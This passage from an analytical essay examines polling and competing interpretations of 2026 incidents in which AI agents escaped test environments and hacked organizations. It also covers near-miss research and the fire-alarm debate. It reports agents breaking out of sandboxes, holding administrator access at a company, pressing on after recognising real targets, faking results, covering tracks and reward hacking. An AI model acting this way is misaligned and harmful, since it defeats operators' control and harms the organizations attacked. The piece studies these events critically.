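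The YouGov polls before and after OpenAI's disclosure suggest the same split. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66 to 56 percent, while among Independents it rose from 59 to 65. These are small groups, so some of the movement is chance. But in AP-NORC's late September poll, about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026 this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

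Most of this realignment probably has little to do with the incidents, since much of it could have happened at any time over two or three years. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and people tend to take their party's side. Because of the realignment, the same warning now reaches two audiences who trust different sources, and disaster researchers put considerable weight on whether people trust whoever is warning them.

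### The surge of attention in September

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

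In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days ending September 20, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. This figure measures attention to the companies' appeals, not to the break-ins, and respondents often overstate how closely they follow the news.

A better measure of awareness would repeat a question from just before the disclosures, such as the one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) about how much people had "heard, read, or seen" about AI. That survey of 1,320 adults ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers would also need to ask what people had heard, because someone can hear a great deal about AI from news about data centers.

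Most people polled in September wanted action on AI. Reuters reports that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

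It is hard to credit the incidents with any of this. A Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters had already found in May that they largely agreed AI needed regulation. By late September, people had heard about the break-ins, the resignation and the companies' own appeals, so no poll taken then can separate their effects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on fieldwork from September 18–21, during these events. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings.

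The incidents may have changed how much AI matters to people who were already worried about it. Before the incidents, The Argument, an American magazine, found that 25 percent of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but didn't rank it as an important issue. Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. People who hold both views aren't necessarily confused, since concerns like rent are more immediate, but they are unlikely to change their vote because of AI. Asking voters again whether AI is among their top two issues would show more about the effect of the summer's incidents than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

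### Three readings of the same events

People who did follow the story had to choose between explanations, because the companies, security specialists and AI safety researchers described the events differently.

Anthropic attributes its own incidents mainly to a misconfigured test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access and saw no sign of a model pursuing "a goal of its own." The story's headline says the models hacked the organizations "on their own." A reader could conclude from the headline that the models had rebelled, and from the company's explanation that someone had left internet access on by mistake.

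Other people saw an ordinary security failure. Some security researchers called the attack on Hugging Face loud and its techniques old. They had good reason to, because a human intruder could have used the same weaknesses and the repairs were familiar. California's emergency office made a similar point when it explained why the state's reporting law didn't cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

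METR, whose researchers later helped investigate OpenAI's agents, saw the incidents as part of a pattern of AI systems acting against the wishes of the people in charge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that a May report by METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to cover their tracks. On this reading, the break-ins were an early, limited form of loss of control. METR exists to look for this danger, so it may be quick to see it. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, which most commentators never had.

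The three readings conflict less than they seem to, because each explains a different part of what happened. Misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached the internet, but it explains OpenAI's case poorly, since OpenAI's agents found another way out within hours of a repair. Weak security explains how the agents got into Hugging Face but not why they tried. Explaining that requires an account of their aims, and many of the agents had noted in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their task.

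Anthropic's point about goals doesn't rule out loss of control either. An agent that ignores its limits to finish an assigned task has still escaped its operator's control. The misconfiguration explanation is most plausible for the model that mistook a real company's systems for part of the exercise, and least plausible for the runs in which a model recognized that the target was real and continued.

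Further tests could help show how much weight each reading deserves. METR wants independent investigators to run the models again in similar situations, search the training data for earlier cases, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. If the models misbehave only when told they are in a simulation, the misconfigured test explains most of what happened. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time most people will have made up their minds.

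The public seems to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. There is no earlier result to compare this with, but a third is a modest share two months after news that agents had attacked a company without being told to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many evidently hold both fears and rank the more familiar one higher. That ranking may be right, since criminals already use AI and nobody has died as a result of an agent escaping.

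### Why a lucky escape can make people careless

How people describe an event affects what they do next, particularly when it could have gone much worse. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped checks under time pressure. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission because the sun happened to be in the wrong position.

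The manager had made the same decisions each time. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission, a near miss, as when it had gone smoothly, and much lower when the craft was lost.

Dillon and Tinsley then had people operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Those who had learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive. They understood the odds of damage as well as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them.

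Some relaxing after a lucky escape is reasonable. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that an unfamiliar test has a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, which averages 30 percent. One safe run makes the lower figure more likely, and by Bayes' rule the average falls to about 24 percent:

(0.9 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 24%

The team has learned something, but a 24 percent chance of disaster is still very high. If it had known from the start that the risk was 30 percent, the safe run should not have changed its estimate. The rover's operators did know their risk from the start, so their extra confidence was a mistake.

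In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen became more willing to take the risk again. The remedy was to make clear in the description that disaster had almost happened, which led people to choose more protection. The settings included a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Participants mostly responded to imagined situations, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain.

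Both kinds of description circulated in 2026. In the first, a test was set up wrongly, the models did what the test required, nobody was hurt, and the companies have fixed the problem. All of that can be true of Anthropic's incidents, and it describes a disaster that didn't happen. In the second, which can also be true, agents held administrator control inside another company for up to 39 hours, and the damage stayed small largely because they were looking for the answers to a test. If the research carries over, people who hear only the first description will accept the next risky test more readily than people who hear the second.

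A pollster could check this by giving each half of a sample one of the two descriptions and asking everyone whether companies should run such tests again. The result would matter more for the companies' own staff, because they decide whether to rerun a test, as the rover's operators decided whether to drive. In May, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hurt nobody, and people under pressure to finish could easily have taken that as evidence that such escapes were harmless.

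A claim that an event was almost a disaster also has to be true. A company or journalist who calls every odd transcript a near-disaster is issuing false alarms, and the tornado research suggests that these do some harm, though less than people fear. An honest account would name what kept the event from causing serious harm.

### The argument over fire alarms

Researchers concerned about advanced AI had been arguing for years about whether such an event would make people act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the pessimistic case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

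Yudkowsky started from the smoke-filled room, where people stayed put because the others looked calm. He argued that a fire alarm is valuable mainly because it tells everyone at once that everyone else has heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. Smoke under the door is better evidence of fire. He argued that AI would produce no such signal. Experts would keep disagreeing about how close the technology was until very late, and anyone who reacted early would look silly. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

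Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thinks, in the smoke experiment or elsewhere. People also come to act on dangers such as climate change through argument and accumulating evidence, without one decisive signal. If so, looking for an alarm is the wrong way to think about the problem, and smaller signals, such as surveys of experts or public statements by respected people, can each make concern a little easier to express.

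Yudkowsky later returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his coauthor on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, answers its title question with "Maybe." A warning shot is an event that raises much more alarm about AI while there is still time to act. They give several reasons not to count on one:

- The signs will be ambiguous. AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, and people responded with "a collective shrug" because the tests were contrived and the attempts infrequent.
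- Each step will look like old news. When AIs try a little harder to escape, they predict, "it won't be news."
- A system clever enough to be the real danger won't make a clumsy attempt that people can stop. A visible disaster will therefore come from a weaker system, and companies can draw the wrong lesson from it.
- Governments respond badly to shocks unless someone has prepared. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 didn't lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many people suspected a laboratory leak.

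### How the arguments fared in 2026

The prediction that people would shrug off an AI incident was largely wrong about institutions. Escaping agents made national news. Anthropic halted its hacking tests within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, OpenAI paused some of its training, and California and the European Commission began to consider gaps in their rules. Yudkowsky and Soares did write that a minor disaster might turn the public against AI, but they expected a weaker response than this.

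Their prediction about ambiguity was more accurate. Months after the break-ins, informed people still disagreed about whether they had seen a loss of control or a badly configured test. Their claim about preparation also looks right so far. Governor Newsom's September order drew on ideas from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, so some proposals already existed when the incidents happened. Preparation can also lead a country to speed up. The United States accelerated its own program after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump resists a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage.

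Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with engineering holds up only in part. NASA traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to probable causes and changed the spacecraft, whereas they say AI companies merely retrain a misbehaving model until the problem becomes rare. But OpenAI did look for a cause in 2026. Its agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after getting around restrictions, which is a real lead but doesn't show which training produced the attack.

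Yudkowsky's 2017 claim is harder to test, because it concerns what people will know just before a much more capable system arrives, and a skeptic can always reply that the alarm is still to come. But one part can be checked now, his expectation that people who voiced alarm would suffer socially. By September 2026, heads of AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, and Americans who favored one outnumbered those who opposed it by more than four to one. Worry about AI is no longer embarrassing in the way he described, at least in the United States.

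Grace's account fits the polls best. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before any agent reached Hugging Face, and concern didn't visibly jump after the disclosures, as we'd expect if it builds gradually from many sources. But that process is slow, and if the next incident resembles the last, the dangerous part may be over in a weekend. Public opinion will then matter only through the precautions that companies and governments have already taken.

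Coxon's resignation also fits Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's. In the smoke-filled room, one person saying something was wrong might have been enough to get the others moving. Coxon did roughly that, and people paid attention, though a resignation shows only that one well-placed person was worried.

People also know what to do when a fire alarm rings, an advantage that neither side discusses much. They don't know what to do about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Seven of the people interviewed after Hawaii's missile alert had given much the same reason for doing nothing.
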